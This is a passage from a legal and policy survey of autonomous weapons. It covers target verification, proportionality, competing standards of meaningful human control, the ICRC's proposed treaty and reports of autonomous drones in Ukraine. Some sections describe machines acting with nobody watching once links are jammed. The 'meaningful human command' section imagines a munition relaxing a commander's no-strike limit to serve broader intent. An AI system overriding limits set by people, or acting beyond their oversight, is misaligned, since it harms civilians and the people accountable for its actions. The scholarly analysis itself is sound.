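3. **Legal characterization.** The attacker applies the law to the facts and determines whether the thing is a military objective that no other rule protects.
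4. **Individuating the target.** The attacker confirms that the object about to be hit is the one to which the first three steps relate.

The crew in the valley can do much of the first three before launch. They can study the enemy's radars, test how well the weapon recognizes them, and conclude that radars of this type are military objectives. But before launch they cannot confirm that a particular object is such a radar, because they have no object to examine.

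Sari's case depends on the claim that the duty to verify targets applies to specific objects, not categories. The wording of the duty supports this, since it requires attackers to verify "the objectives to be attacked". An attacker who knows that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives may still not know whether the shape on a screen is a launcher or an ordinary lorry.

Sari also cites judgments of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. In the case of Pavle Strugar, charged over the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the defence could not rely on a bare assertion that enemy forces might have been inside the walls. The judges looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, the appeal judges refused to accept that the general character of a zone made attacks there lawful. By the same logic, a commander could not declare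 the whole valley a military zone and treat everything in it as verified. These cases concerned people who used conventional weapons, so they help show what attackers must verify, but not whether a machine may carry out the last step.

NATO's planned targeting process shows how the four parts fit together. Staff find a possible target, compile a file on it, test the quality of the intelligence and decide whether an attack would be lawful. The people who carry out the attack must still positively identify the target immediately beforehand. Headquarters has approved a description, perhaps weeks earlier, and someone must match it to a real object. When the weapon is autonomous, the machine does this matching.

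The duty to verify a target continues until the strike. The British military manual requires forces to review target lists constantly as new information arrives, and gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective once the unit has moved. Danish and Norwegian manuals also warn that putting something on an approved list does not complete the duty. An assessment made at activation can therefore be incomplete because the weapon has not found its target, and can later become out of date.

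### The Harpy and a weapon modelled on the SPICE-250

Sari compares two weapons to show how people and machines might share the work. The Harpy flies to an area its operators have chosen and circles there, searching for radar signals. It compares each signal with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars and dives on a radar that matches. If the radar stops transmitting before impact, the weapon automatically aborts the attack.

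The second case is partly hypothetical. The SPICE-250, made by the Israeli company Rafael, is a guided munition that uses machine learning to recognize types of target through its camera. In normal use, an operator assigns a particular target to each weapon before release. Rafael has said that if the weapon cannot find that target, users' policies and rules of engagement would determine whether it may strike something else, and that automatic selection of a second target might be added later. Sari imagines a similar weapon that searches an area for two types of target, mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns, whose positions nobody knows at launch.

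| Part of verification | Harpy | Weapon modelled on the SPICE-250 |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Humans compile the library of radar signals and choose the area; the weapon detects signals there | Humans supply profiles of both target types and choose the area; the weapon searches it and detects objects |
| Assessing reliability | Humans set the confidence required; the weapon tests each signal against it | Humans set the confidence required; the weapon tests each object against learned visual features |
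| Legal characterization | Humans decide before launch that these radars are military objectives | Humans decide this before launch for each target type, but the division is less clear if the weapon changes its own profiles |
| Individuating the target | The weapon matches a particular signal and dives on its source | The weapon classifies a particular object, tracks it and confirms the match before striking |

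In both cases, humans make the legal judgment about the category and the machine applies it to an individual object, but the machine's share is much larger in the second case. The Harpy recognizes its target by the same feature that defines the category, a hostile radar signal. The camera-guided weapon has to rely on visual features that self-propelled guns usually have, such as tracks and a long barrel. A construction machine with tracks and a raised boom might look similar enough to cause a false match. The radar signal is a more direct clue, but an enemy could broadcast a copy of it from a decoy.

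The second weapon must also keep track of its target. Suppose it identifies a gun that then drives under a bridge, and a tracked excavator comes out on the other side. If the weapon mistakes the excavator for the gun, it is about to hit the wrong object even though its original identification was correct. The Harpy largely avoids this problem because it attacks as soon as it confirms a match.

Finally, the second weapon may have to select between a gun in a field and an air-defence vehicle outside a clinic. Humans set the ranking criteria before launch. If those criteria reflect only military value, the weapon may select the vehicle, even when destroying the gun would bring a similar advantage with less danger to civilians. The rule on choosing the objective least dangerous to civilians from several equivalent ones applies here, but the crew cannot apply it fully in advance because they do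 not know which targets the weapon will compare.

If the weapon learns while searching, and so alters its target profiles or the confidence it requires, it no longer simply applies the category that humans approved. It may gradually change what counts as a self-propelled gun, and therefore which objects it treats as lawful targets.

### The dilemma for the ICRC

Sari uses this analysis to present the ICRC with a dilemma. If humans must make all the legal assessments by activation, every use of an autonomous weapon is unlawful, because they cannot identify the particular target by then and so can never complete verification. Lieblich and Benvenisti accept a similar conclusion, but the ICRC proposes to ban only some of these weapons and restrict the others, so it does not. Sari recommends the alternative, which is to accept that a machine may carry out part of the legal assessment.

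The ICRC could reply that the crew judge the whole category before launch, including the likely civilian harm, and that the weapon only detects that a certain object emits the signal. Matching the signal would then be one of the technical tasks that the ICRC already leaves to machines.

Sari doubts that anyone can separate technical tasks from legal ones so neatly. A weapon that collects data and checks whether it matches a profile with a required level of confidence is doing some of what Article 57 requires of attackers. The objection is fair, but the reply still holds in some settings. When a Harpy searches an empty stretch of desert where only enemy radars could produce the signal, a correct match settles the legal question, and the crew can estimate beforehand how often the weapon will match correctly. When a weapon searches for utility trucks that soldiers have borrowed, a correct match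 shows only that the object is a truck, and someone must still find out who is using it.

The dilemma therefore weakens the ICRC's general principle more than its practical proposals. Restricting the weapons to objects that are military by nature, in places without civilians, leaves few legal questions to the machine. The principle would be easier to defend if it required humans to make every legal judgment that a correct match does not settle. The wider dispute about delegation includes whether a machine could ever make those judgments lawfully.

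### Three ways to comply after activation

If verification continues after activation, the duties that depend on it do too. Sari argues that the proportionality rule applies only once there is a specific target, because nobody can weigh the harm and advantage of a strike without knowing what it will hit and what is nearby. This is a minority view. William Boothby, for example, has suggested that the rule applies earlier, during the process that leads up to the weapon identifying a military objective. Sari stresses that the later starting point does not excuse those who plan the attack, who must arrange in advance for someone or something to make the remaining assessments. They can do this in three ways.

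The weapon can send information about the target and its surroundings back to an operator, who judges whether the strike would be lawful. Sari expects this to slow the attack. It also requires a working link and a picture that shows more than the target. The weapon must wait for the operator's answer, as it does under target approval, because under supervision alone it could strike before the operator had finished the assessment.

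They can automate the assessment. Sari reports near-universal agreement that proportionality is among the hardest rules to apply, and considers current AI unable to make the contextual value judgments it requires. Better image recognition would help estimate how many civilians are nearby, but the weapon would also need current information about how much the radar matters to the commander's plan. If the bombers have already turned back, destroying the radar may have lost most of its value, though nothing visible in the valley has changed.

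Or they can program the weapon to disengage whenever it detects a risk to civilians. The weapon then never has to weigh lives against military advantage, but it abandons many attacks that a human could lawfully have approved. Sari notes that avoiding all risk to civilian objects is harder than avoiding risk to people, because most places where armies fight have houses, cars and power lines.

The ICRC would not accept the third way as sufficient, because it holds that technical features such as automatic deactivation do not by themselves fulfil the duty to take all feasible precautions. If another available weapon would let a human intervene and so reduce civilian harm, the law may require the attacker to use it. This applies even when the autonomous weapon works as designed but acts too fast for anyone to stop it.

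Sari partly agrees. If human operators can feasibly verify the target with greater confidence than the machine, the duty to do everything feasible requires their involvement, other things being equal. But if involving them would add little protection and the delay would destroy the military advantage, Sari would allow the machine to perform all four parts of verification, provided it can do so reliably enough. This exception could be wide, because armed forces often value autonomous weapons for their speed, and a commander who has planned around that speed will find it easy to argue that human involvement is not feasible.

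### A civilian vehicle that arrives after launch

Proportionality shows how the two views differ in practice. Suppose the crew launches a munition over the valley, and forty minutes later a radar on a lorry starts transmitting. A minibus with eight civilians on board has just parked beside it. The lorry is a lawful target, but a strike would probably kill everyone in the minibus.

On the ICRC's view, an investigator would first look at what the crew knew at launch. If the road was open to civilian traffic, the crew could have foreseen that a vehicle might stop near a radar, so they had to consider the possibility that a full minibus would be beside the target when the weapon struck. If eight deaths would be excessive for one radar, they should have excluded the road from the search area or chosen another weapon. If soldiers had closed the road and the crew had good reason to expect it to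 stay empty, the launch may have been lawful even though eight people died. A supervisor who saw the minibus in time would still have had to stop the strike.

The duty to cancel an attack applies when the danger "becomes apparent", so an army might seem able to escape the duty by using a weapon that sends no information back to its crew. The ICRC answers that attackers must also gather information where feasible, and may have to choose a weapon that allows rapid intervention over one that does not.

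On Sari's view, the proportionality assessment is required when the weapon selects the lorry, with the minibus already there. A human who saw both could refuse the strike, and suitable software might recognize the minibus and disengage. But a weapon that senses only radar signals, as the Harpy does in Sari's description, cannot detect the minibus, so it can neither assess the harm nor disengage. Without other sensors, it also has no picture to send to a human. The Harpy performs its share of verification well, but it can satisfy Sari's approach only where the crew has good grounds to expect no civilians near any radar. In practice, this restriction is close to the ICRC's.

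For a weapon that can see its surroundings, the two views lead to different results. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that a minibus with eight people will be beside the radar when it starts transmitting. The expected toll is 0.8 deaths per strike. A commander might accept that average, even though one strike in ten would kill eight people. The ICRC's insistence on "any and all possible strikes" rules out relying on the average. If eight deaths would be excessive, the crew is not allowed to launch, and the army also loses the nine in ten strikes when no minibus would be there. With a reliable check after selecting the target, the weapon could carry out those nine strikes and hold back from the tenth.

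A later check can therefore protect civilians and also permit more attacks, which is the main attraction of Sari's approach. Both benefits depend on how reliable the check is. If the software misses one minibus in four, about two or three in a hundred such launches would each kill eight people. The ICRC's approach avoids this risk because it does not rely on a check during the attack to make an otherwise unacceptable launch lawful.

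Governments can now test both answers on a common set of cases. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) describes fictional wars in which lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) are one possible means of attack. UNIDIR launched the compendium in July 2026 with 43 scenarios and deliberately left its legal questions unanswered (Puscas, 2026, *Navigating International Humanitarian Law in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*). Users start with a basic situation, then change conditions such as the presence of civilians or the quality of communications and reconsider their conclusions. One general question is what a commander needs to know both when deciding to deploy the weapon and during its later use, so users need not assume that the legal work ends at activation.

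One scenario concerns a strike on air defences in the urban area around Beta Prime, a major city in one of the fictional states. The ICRC's proposed limits would exclude autonomous weapons there because civilians are present. Sari's approach would not exclude them automatically, but a weapon that can detect only radar signals could not detect the surrounding flats. A weapon with a camera and a data link could refer the decision to a human until the enemy jammed the link. It would then have to assess proportionality itself or disengage. If it were programmed to disengage whenever civilian buildings were at risk, it would rarely strike anything in a city.

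The two approaches would probably differ more in another scenario, which Persi Paoli and colleagues call "Roadway security under civilian ambiguity". If civilians come and go along a road, the ICRC's limits would rule out using autonomous weapons there. Sari's approach could allow a strike on a military vehicle during a gap in civilian traffic, if a human or the weapon could reliably determine that the gap was real and would last until impact.

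## What oversight do the intermediate positions require?

Some scholars think that requiring a person to approve every target is too strict, but that existing law alone is not enough. Most of them would add a standard of human control to the law, but they disagree about whether it should concern the weapon, its user's knowledge, the work of the whole military organisation, or the circumstances in which the weapon operates.

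Two cases illustrate the differences. In one, a frigate's crew on the open sea switches the ship's anti-missile gun to automatic mode. The gun fires at objects that approach with the speed and path of a missile, while an officer watches and can stop it. In the other, an army unit launches a munition to spend an hour searching the fields and roads beside a town for enemy troop carriers. It has a camera and a radio link that the enemy may jam. Few people object to the gun, but the munition is more troubling because buses and lorries use the same roads.

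### The elements of control

In their 2016 briefing paper, Roff and Moyes left the required amount of control to negotiation, but they did set out what control consists of. They began with technology in general and asked what allows people to use a tool to get the result they intend. Their answer has four elements:

1. The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent. Users can find out why it acted as it did, and a malfunction does not turn into a catastrophe.
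2. The user has accurate information about the aim, the technology and the place of use.
3. A person starts the process while that information is still relevant, and timely intervention remains possible.
4. Identifiable people answer for the outcome, and know in advance that they will.

In the third element, "timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days, and where a system works faster than people can react, another system or process may intervene. The frigate's gun therefore meets the list's requirements fairly easily. It reacts to a narrow class of objects, the crew know what else is in the area, and they switch it on because of a present threat. If the officer is too slow to stop a mistake, an automatic block on firing at aircraft that transmit a civilian code could count as timely intervention. The munition does worse on the second and third elements because the unit's information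 about traffic gets older throughout the hour.

Roff and Moyes also require control over each attack, by a commander close enough to the fighting to make the legal judgment. A general's order to clear the province would not be enough, and a weapon may not move from one attack to the next without a new human order. They accept that one attack can include several objects, and that nobody has settled how far apart those objects may be or how long the attack may last. A munition with a single warhead avoids this problem. But if a drone with four missiles destroys a troop carrier north of a town and another to the south forty minutes later, that looks like two attacks, and the second would need its own order. Without a limit on what counts as one attack, they fear, armies will define the word so broadly that commanders know almost nothing about the places their weapons strike.

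The obvious objection is that every element is a matter of degree, so two armies could assess the same munition against the same list and reach opposite conclusions. Roff and Moyes reply that states must choose the thresholds politically, and that the elements identify what to negotiate. This is reasonable in a paper for diplomats, but the unit beside the town has no thresholds to apply until states agree on them.

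In the later essay for CERL, Roff insists that control means processes and rules, and argues that nobody has ever had physical control of a weapon after releasing it, whether an arrow or a nuclear missile. Roff borrows two terms from American military doctrine. Positive control ensures that forces carry out authorized instructions, and negative control prevents unauthorized use. On the frigate, positive control means that the gun fires when a missile comes, and negative control means that it does not fire at a passing helicopter.

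Roff also imagines a combat aircraft that flies to a set location, assesses enemy threats, selects a missile, fires it and returns home. In Roff's view, this aircraft might or might not satisfy meaningful human control. The essay and the 2016 paper are compatible if the flight involves only one attack. If the aircraft then fired at a second, distant threat, it would need a new order under the 2016 paper.

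A critic might object that written rules alone protect nobody. Roff responds that requiring a person to pull the trigger can be worse, because people who insist on this may end up preferring an unguided mortar to a more accurate autonomous weapon. That is a good argument against treating a trigger pull as sufficient, but it does not show that rules are sufficient when nobody can apply them to the vehicle in front of the munition's camera.

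In *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Kwik (2022) tries to turn the standard into something commanders could use. Kwik looks for common ground among earlier definitions and arranges the elements of control by how they support one another. Control begins with awareness of the weapon and the situation. Awareness informs "weaponeering" (choosing a weapon and how to use it against a given target) and "context control" (limiting the circumstances in which it operates). Awareness and context control make prediction possible, and these elements together support accountability. Awareness can fail because users are poorly trained on the system, trust it too much or know too little about the surroundings.

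The munition shows why these links matter. Suppose six buses an hour use each road near the town, and the software independently mistakes one bus in 200 for a troop carrier. If the munition searches one road for an hour, the chance that it mistakes at least one bus for a target is about 3%. If it searches four roads for two hours, the chance is about 21%. The commander can therefore cut the risk from 21% to 3% by limiting the search area and time, without improving the software. The frigate has less need of such limits because there is little civilian traffic around it at sea.

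Kwik's framework is open to the same complaint as the 2016 list, since it does not specify whether 3% is low enough. But under it, a commander who lacks awareness should narrow the search or choose another weapon. The framework also makes excuses easier to detect. A unit that cannot say how many buses use the road has no basis for its prediction, however well it understands the munition.

### A minimum drawn from existing law

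Governments can still use the phrase "meaningful human control" for very different arrangements. Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for Meaningful Human Control*, illustrates this with three imaginary states. One requires a human to give informed approval for each possible action, another requires a human who can oversee and veto, and the third regards the original programming as enough control. Crootof sees benefits in keeping a standard for new technology imprecise while states build agreement around it, but wants an "interpretive floor" to limit the vagueness.

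Existing humanitarian law is the minimum standard, so every attack must still meet its requirements of distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions. Governments may use meaningful human control to add to these rules, but they may not interpret it in a way that conflicts with them or prioritize it in a way that weakens people's existing protection.

Under the floor, a government could not excuse an indiscriminate launch of the munition by pointing out that humans wrote the software. Nor could it choose artillery for the sake of human control if the shells would kill more civilians and the munition could do the job equally well. Similarly, if the frigate is escorting a passenger ferry, requiring a person to approve every shot from the gun might let a missile reach the ferry, contrary to the standard's aim of protecting people.

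An attack that breaks the rules on distinction or proportionality is already unlawful. Crootof's floor is meant to stop governments from interpreting a new standard in a way that dilutes those rules. States would have to add any further protection themselves. The floor therefore gives no basis for choosing between the three imaginary states, since each could respect it on the open sea. Beside the town, the state that relies on programming alone would find it much harder to do so.

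### Control across a military organisation

Merel Ekelhof thinks control should not be defined by the relationship between a weapon and its operator, as it usually is. *Autonomous weapons: Operationalizing meaningful human control* (Ekelhof 2018) draws on interviews and conversations with more than 50 people involved in military targeting. It follows the F-16 pilot who cannot see the target through cloud, but whose target others have already reviewed.

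In a routine attack with a crewed aircraft, the pilot receives a file with the target's coordinates, an estimate of civilian harm and a recommended type and number of bombs, then presses the release switch when the aircraft's computer suggests it. If control means informed deliberation by the operator, the pilot may not have control over this attack.

Ekelhof concludes that people should ask whether the military organisation controls the critical targeting decisions. Different people set objectives, approve targets, estimate civilian harm and choose weapons, often before anyone has picked the one to be used in the attack. Control is therefore "distributed", and a standard that covers only the final moment leaves out most of it. Ekelhof warns that regulation based on a misunderstanding of current practice could weaken existing law.

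This approach suits the frigate well, because the people who tested the gun, wrote the rules for its use and ordered it into automatic mode contribute more to control than the officer does in the few seconds before it fires. The approach is less reassuring for the munition, because nobody in the organisation has examined the particular vehicle it will hit.

Spreading control among many people also makes it easier for each to assume that somebody else has checked. Ekelhof's approach partly addresses this by identifying who makes each critical decision and when. An army could list the decisions and write a name beside each. For the munition, the entry for confirming the particular vehicle would stay blank unless somebody used the video link or the army allowed software to do the confirming. Ekelhof still thinks meaningful human control could help set the threshold of acceptable behaviour, but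 only once people recognize that control is distributed.

DiNapoli, the army lawyer who wants the Pentagon to abandon the language of loops, includes a similar idea in a proposal for American policy. Under the proposal, control of a system would generally be meaningful if a human keeps the "ability to understand and shape its outcomes". People can exercise control as designers and testers, as operators or as supervisors, and less involvement in one role requires more in another. How much each person must understand depends on their role. A soldier who fires a mortar does not need to know Newton's laws, but the army should not issue a mortar whose designers did not know how it worked.

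DiNapoli's proposed control standard would cover the development, selection and engagement of targets, whether or not the software is part of a weapon. In a 2020 exercise, the US Army tested one system that combined data about possible targets, another that recognized threats and generated coordinates, and a third that matched targets with weapons. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not apply to these systems because none of them is itself a weapon.

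According to DiNapoli, the Pentagon already does most of this without calling it control. The United States told the UN in 2024 that the key issue was ensuring that machines help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. DiNapoli asks how a state could ensure that except through control, and suggests that American officials reject the word because they take it to mean manual control.

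Unlike most earlier definitions, DiNapoli's does not require an ability to intervene. DiNapoli considers that requirement too narrow and contrary to what states do, citing a count of at least 30 countries with defensive systems that have some autonomy. The count is weaker evidence than it looks, because operators supervise nearly all of these systems and can at least switch them off. The frigate's gun would meet DiNapoli's definition because its designers have built human judgments about threats into the software. It would also meet a definition that requires an ability to intervene, because an officer can stop it from firing again after a first wrong shot, even if the officer cannot prevent that shot.

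The munition is an example of why trading one form of control for another can be a problem. DiNapoli compares a commander to a father who lets a small child walk ahead on a park path but takes the child's hand at a busy road. By that reasoning, an operator should watch the munition closely near the town. But if jamming cuts the link, the operator can't watch it, and the only control left is the earlier design and testing, which cannot reveal that a bus has just stopped beside a troop carrier. The unit could still influence the outcome by programming the munition to hold fire when it loses contact. DiNapoli's definition would be safer if it required this in places where testing cannot replace supervision.

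Other critics think human control is impossible because machines process too much data too quickly. DiNapoli replies that a conductor need not play every instrument to control an orchestra. The comparison works for the gun, whose crew can judge its overall performance over many firings. It works less well for a strike beside a town, where a single error may kill a busload of people before the human supervisor notices it.

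DiNapoli also gives a moral reason for keeping humans involved. In the example, an autonomous drone follows enemy fighters out of a crowded street and fires when fewer civilians are near, killing several civilians when none would have been near one block later. DiNapoli treats the strike as lawful and suggests that a human might have waited. But if the fighters would have been just as easy to hit a block later, the duty to minimize civilian harm arguably required the drone's users to make it wait. The example is therefore better evidence for stricter precautions than for a human quality that the law leaves out.

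### Strict control with agreed exceptions

Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini reject any single formula for all weapons. They find the Dutch reliance on planning too permissive and a ban on all autonomous targeting too strict. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), they argue that control is meaningful only if it lets humans perform three roles.

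The human must be a "fail-safe actor" who prevents a malfunction from harming civilians. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that image-recognition systems have mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, errors that a person would easily avoid. So a weapon that makes fewer mistakes than soldiers on average may still make some that a soldier would have caught. The human must also be an "accountability attractor", so that a court can hold somebody responsible for a crime. Finally, the human must be a "moral agency enactor", who makes the decisions that they believe would violate human dignity if a machine made them.

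They turn these roles into rules using if-then statements. The "if" part describes what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. The "then" part sets a minimum level of control, using their version of Sharkey's five levels. By default a person must choose the target, and states may relax this only by international agreement on specific weapons and uses. The table shows the default and their suggested exceptions, with level numbers from an earlier article, Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Filling the Empty Box*.

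| Use | Minimum human role | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Anything without an agreed exception | Choose the target, unaided or from several that software suggests | 1 or 2 |
| Planned strike on a target that people have already chosen | Confirm that nothing relevant has changed | 3 |
| Strike on people, or on objects with people inside, where no civilians are present | Approve the target | 3 |
| Purely defensive use against objects such as shells and missiles | Supervise, with the power to stop the attack | 4 |

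Scholars who take intermediate positions reject level 5, at which nobody can intervene after activation, unless the weapon's use is so tightly limited in time and space that the targeting decision is really the human's. Features that make a weapon less predictable, such as loitering, swarming or learning, count in favour of levels 1 and 2.

The frigate's gun qualifies for supervision while it fires only at missiles. Guns of this type can also fire at aircraft, which may have crews, so the navy could not rely on the exception in that mode. The munition does not qualify for an exception because it loiters, troop carriers have people inside, and civilians are nearby. A person would therefore have to choose the target vehicle.

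The British Brimstone missile has a mode in which it searches for targets inside a "kill box" that its operator has marked out. It cannot loiter, so the operator needs good reason to believe that targets are there. Amoroso and Tamburrini call this a borderline case but would still deny it an exception, because the missile, not its user, selects the target. They add that an earlier version, which worked only in this mode, did not satisfy the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and the Royal Air Force had it modified so that a person could select targets with a laser. By contrast, a salvo of missiles that divide one identified line of tanks among themselves counts as level 1, because the person who fires them has chosen that line.

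The default could be too strict. If states failed to agree on an exception for naval guns, crews would have to select each incoming missile as a target, and some ships would sink. Amoroso and Tamburrini expect that allowing exceptions will make a treaty easier to negotiate, and note that nobody has challenged these defences in international meetings. They also argue that uncertainty about how autonomous weapons will behave justifies putting the burden on whoever wants looser control. That argument is persuasive for new offensive weapons, but for guns that navies have used for decades, writing the exception into the treaty from the start would be safer than waiting for a later agreement.

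They prefer a treaty to national weapons reviews because governments may apply different criteria or change them later. Their treaty would also require training against automation bias, and weapons that can provide understandable explanations for the targets they propose. A state that wanted an exception for a particular use would have to notify the other states and justify it. *Filling the Empty Box* concedes that explanation is difficult with the most advanced learning systems, so this requirement could exclude some weapons even when a person chooses every target.

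### The ICRC's proposed treaty

The ICRC also wants a treaty, but it would regulate the circumstances of use more than the human's exact role. It recommends banning autonomous weapons whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and those designed or used to target people directly. The first ban would probably cover complex swarms that rely on machine learning, because their members can interact in ways that no commander could reasonably anticipate.

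For all other autonomous weapons, the treaty would set binding rules based on the organisation's view of activation. These rules would limit targets and the duration, area and scale of use, prohibit use where civilians are present, and set requirements for supervision and deactivation.

The munition beside the town would not meet the conditions because civilians are present, even if its target profile matched only troop carriers. An operator could still use the same aircraft to find a vehicle and then choose to strike it, since the weapon would not be selecting the target. The frigate's gun meets all the conditions on the open sea because its target, a missile, is military by nature, the engagement is short and an officer is watching.

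Air defence over a city is a harder case because civilians are almost always present. Israel's Iron Dome shoots down rockets aimed at towns, so a literal reading of the ICRC's limit would forbid its autonomous use where people need it. Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow that use under supervision. The ICRC could answer that its limit applies to the area where the weapon may strike, which is the sky above the town. But debris falls on the streets below, so a treaty would need either an explicit exception or a careful definition of the area.

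The two proposals also differ when a munition searches for crewed tanks in a desert with no civilians. The ICRC's limits could permit this if an operator supervised and the search was short and narrow, because a tank is an object that is military by nature. Amoroso and Tamburrini would require a person to approve each attack on a tank, which protects soldiers better on this point because that person could check whether the crew had surrendered.

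Amoroso and Tamburrini criticized the ICRC's 2021 recommendations for lacking a strict default for weapons outside the two bans. The criticism has less force against the ICRC's current text, which restricts "all other" autonomous weapons. The remaining disagreement is about whether supervision is enough once the place, time and type of target are tightly limited.

The ICRC argues that states have set similar limits on weapons before. They banned certain exploding bullets in 1868 and blinding laser weapons in the 1990s, before either had spread widely, and moved from restricting anti-personnel mines to banning them. These precedents show that early bans are possible, but they are less helpful on enforcement. An inspector can recognize an exploding bullet, while a software setting may be all that separates an autonomous drone from one that waits for approval.

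### Command instead of control

The newest proposal would drop the word "control". Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argue that controlling a machine directly defeats the purpose of making it autonomous. A supervisor needs a continuous link, which an enemy can jam, and slows decisions that armies want to speed up. Their alternative adapts "mission command", the practice in many Western armies of telling subordinates what to achieve and why, and letting them decide how. The commander states an intent, sets limits and accepts a level of risk, and the machine acts within those bounds. The term "meaningful human command" comes from a 2023 paper by Kate Devitt, who compared instructions to a weapon with the advance directives that patients leave for their doctors.

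Hepworth and colleagues illustrate the idea with a rescue. A commander orders an uncrewed vehicle to carry a wounded soldier to hospital, to put concealment before speed, and to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle's message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour, and the commander approves when contact returns. They regard this as a success because the vehicle served the larger purpose of saving the soldier.

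The same behaviour is alarming in the munition. Suppose the commander intends to stop troop carriers from reaching a bridge but has ordered no strikes within 200 metres of houses. The link fails, and a troop carrier passes 180 metres from a house. If the munition may relax the limit to serve the commander's intent, it will strike, and any later disapproval will come too late to protect the people in the house. The frigate's gun is less of a problem because the captain can express the intent as a few fixed rules about speed, direction and distance, which the gun can apply without interpretation.

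A human subordinate who receives a broad order has legal duties, training and a fear of punishment, none of which a munition has. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust between people and machines is impossible, but they argue that commanders can develop confidence in a machine through testing and joint training, that it would operate within certified limits, and that humans would keep authority and responsibility. They acknowledge that researchers have not yet defined or measured what it would mean for a machine to understand its orders. Until researchers do, the proposal would be safer to apply to weapons if commanders had to separate limits that a machine may adjust, such as its route, from limits that it may never cross, such as a minimum distance from houses.

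Part of this disagreement is about how to define control. Hepworth and colleagues define meaningful human control as direct oversight with the power to intervene, which is the narrow reading that Roff and DiNapoli reject. A commander who sets the area, the time limit and the conditions for holding fire exercises command under this definition but control under the broader one. In practice, the positions differ when the link fails, because Hepworth and colleagues would then give the machine more discretion, whereas the ICRC would want it deactivated or made harmless.

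## Do human supervisors and approvers keep effective control in practice?

Most of these proposals rely on a person who watches the weapon or approves its targets. Combat reports, accident inquiries and laboratory experiments suggest that these people catch some of a machine's mistakes, but often far fewer than their formal powers would allow. They do worst when they have only seconds to decide, know little beyond what the machine shows them and rarely meet an error. Some of the newest drones appear to operate with nobody watching them.

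### Who supervises the weapons now in use

The ICRC claims that operators watch almost all autonomous weapons other than mines in real time and can intervene, but it gives no source. The paper it cites in the next sentence covers guns and other systems that defend ships and vehicles, and dates from February 2015. The claim is therefore a better guide to long-established defensive weapons than to drones that armies have adopted since then.

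The phrase "can intervene" also covers very different situations. Amanda Musco Eklund's survey of the debate, cited by JURIST, found that some writers ask only for the ability to cancel, suspend or modify an attack, others for "sufficient time for deliberation", and others for the power to step in at any moment. The crew of a Phalanx gun can switch it off, but they have no time to deliberate about a missile that will arrive in a few seconds.

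Loitering munitions are harder to classify. Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, who study how military practice shapes rules on autonomy, catalogued 24 of them in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (2023). Manufacturers usually say an operator authorizes each strike, but several of the munitions seem technically able to attack without an operator's approval.

### Drones in Ukraine

Until recently, most evidence from Ukraine concerned software that performs part of an attack. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* concluded that Ukrainian systems typically do not find, select and engage targets entirely on their own. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, from June 2025, described drones that still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying the target. A developer quoted in Euromaidan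 Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* thought both sides could already automate more but were not doing so widely, and expected adoption to grow within 18 months.

Guidance in the final approach spread fastest. According to Trench Art, it reached short-range explosive quadcopters on a large scale in 2025 and longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. The operator chooses a target, and the drone can complete the strike even if jamming then cuts the link, so the operator may lose the power to call off the attack. This matters little if the link fails two seconds before impact, but much more if it fails a minute before and a civilian car then pulls up.

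A Russian attack on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 seems to have gone further in leaving the choice of target to the drone. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reported that operators had programmed a small drone to fly to a particular petrol station and choose its exact target there by itself, most likely propane tanks. It hit a wall on the way and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, told Kramer that these would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone able to choose its own target.

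The evidence that the drones were autonomous is fairly good, though it comes mainly from officials of a country at war with Russia. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of the about six drones in the group was transmitting. Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside. The computer from the fatal drone was unencrypted, so they could examine its stored terrain images and the code listing the kinds of object it was trained to attack. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model, but the published article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

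If the investigators are right, nobody could have supervised this drone after launch. A person chose the petrol station, so if the whole station was the target, the software chose only which part to hit. If the target was a fuel tank, the software selected it. The deaths are poor evidence that the software confuses civilians with soldiers, since the drone crashed before it reached anything it had chosen. Local air-defence officers told Kramer that Russia was aiming these drones at military recruitment centres and at pumps and fuel tanks at petrol stations. An operator following that plan with a perfect video link could have killed the same people.

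Ukraine has tested systems in Crimea that select targets independently, according to its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, and Meduza knew of no reported deaths from them. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports a claim by a drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, that ten drones near Chasiv Yar cut their communications around mid-2024, searched for Russian soldiers and killed them without any human input into the decision to attack. Ukraine has not confirmed this, and officially it does not field such systems. Small Wars Journal adds that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of interception, but Trench Art describes widespread use of AI guidance, so either the prohibition is narrower than it sounds or units ignore it.

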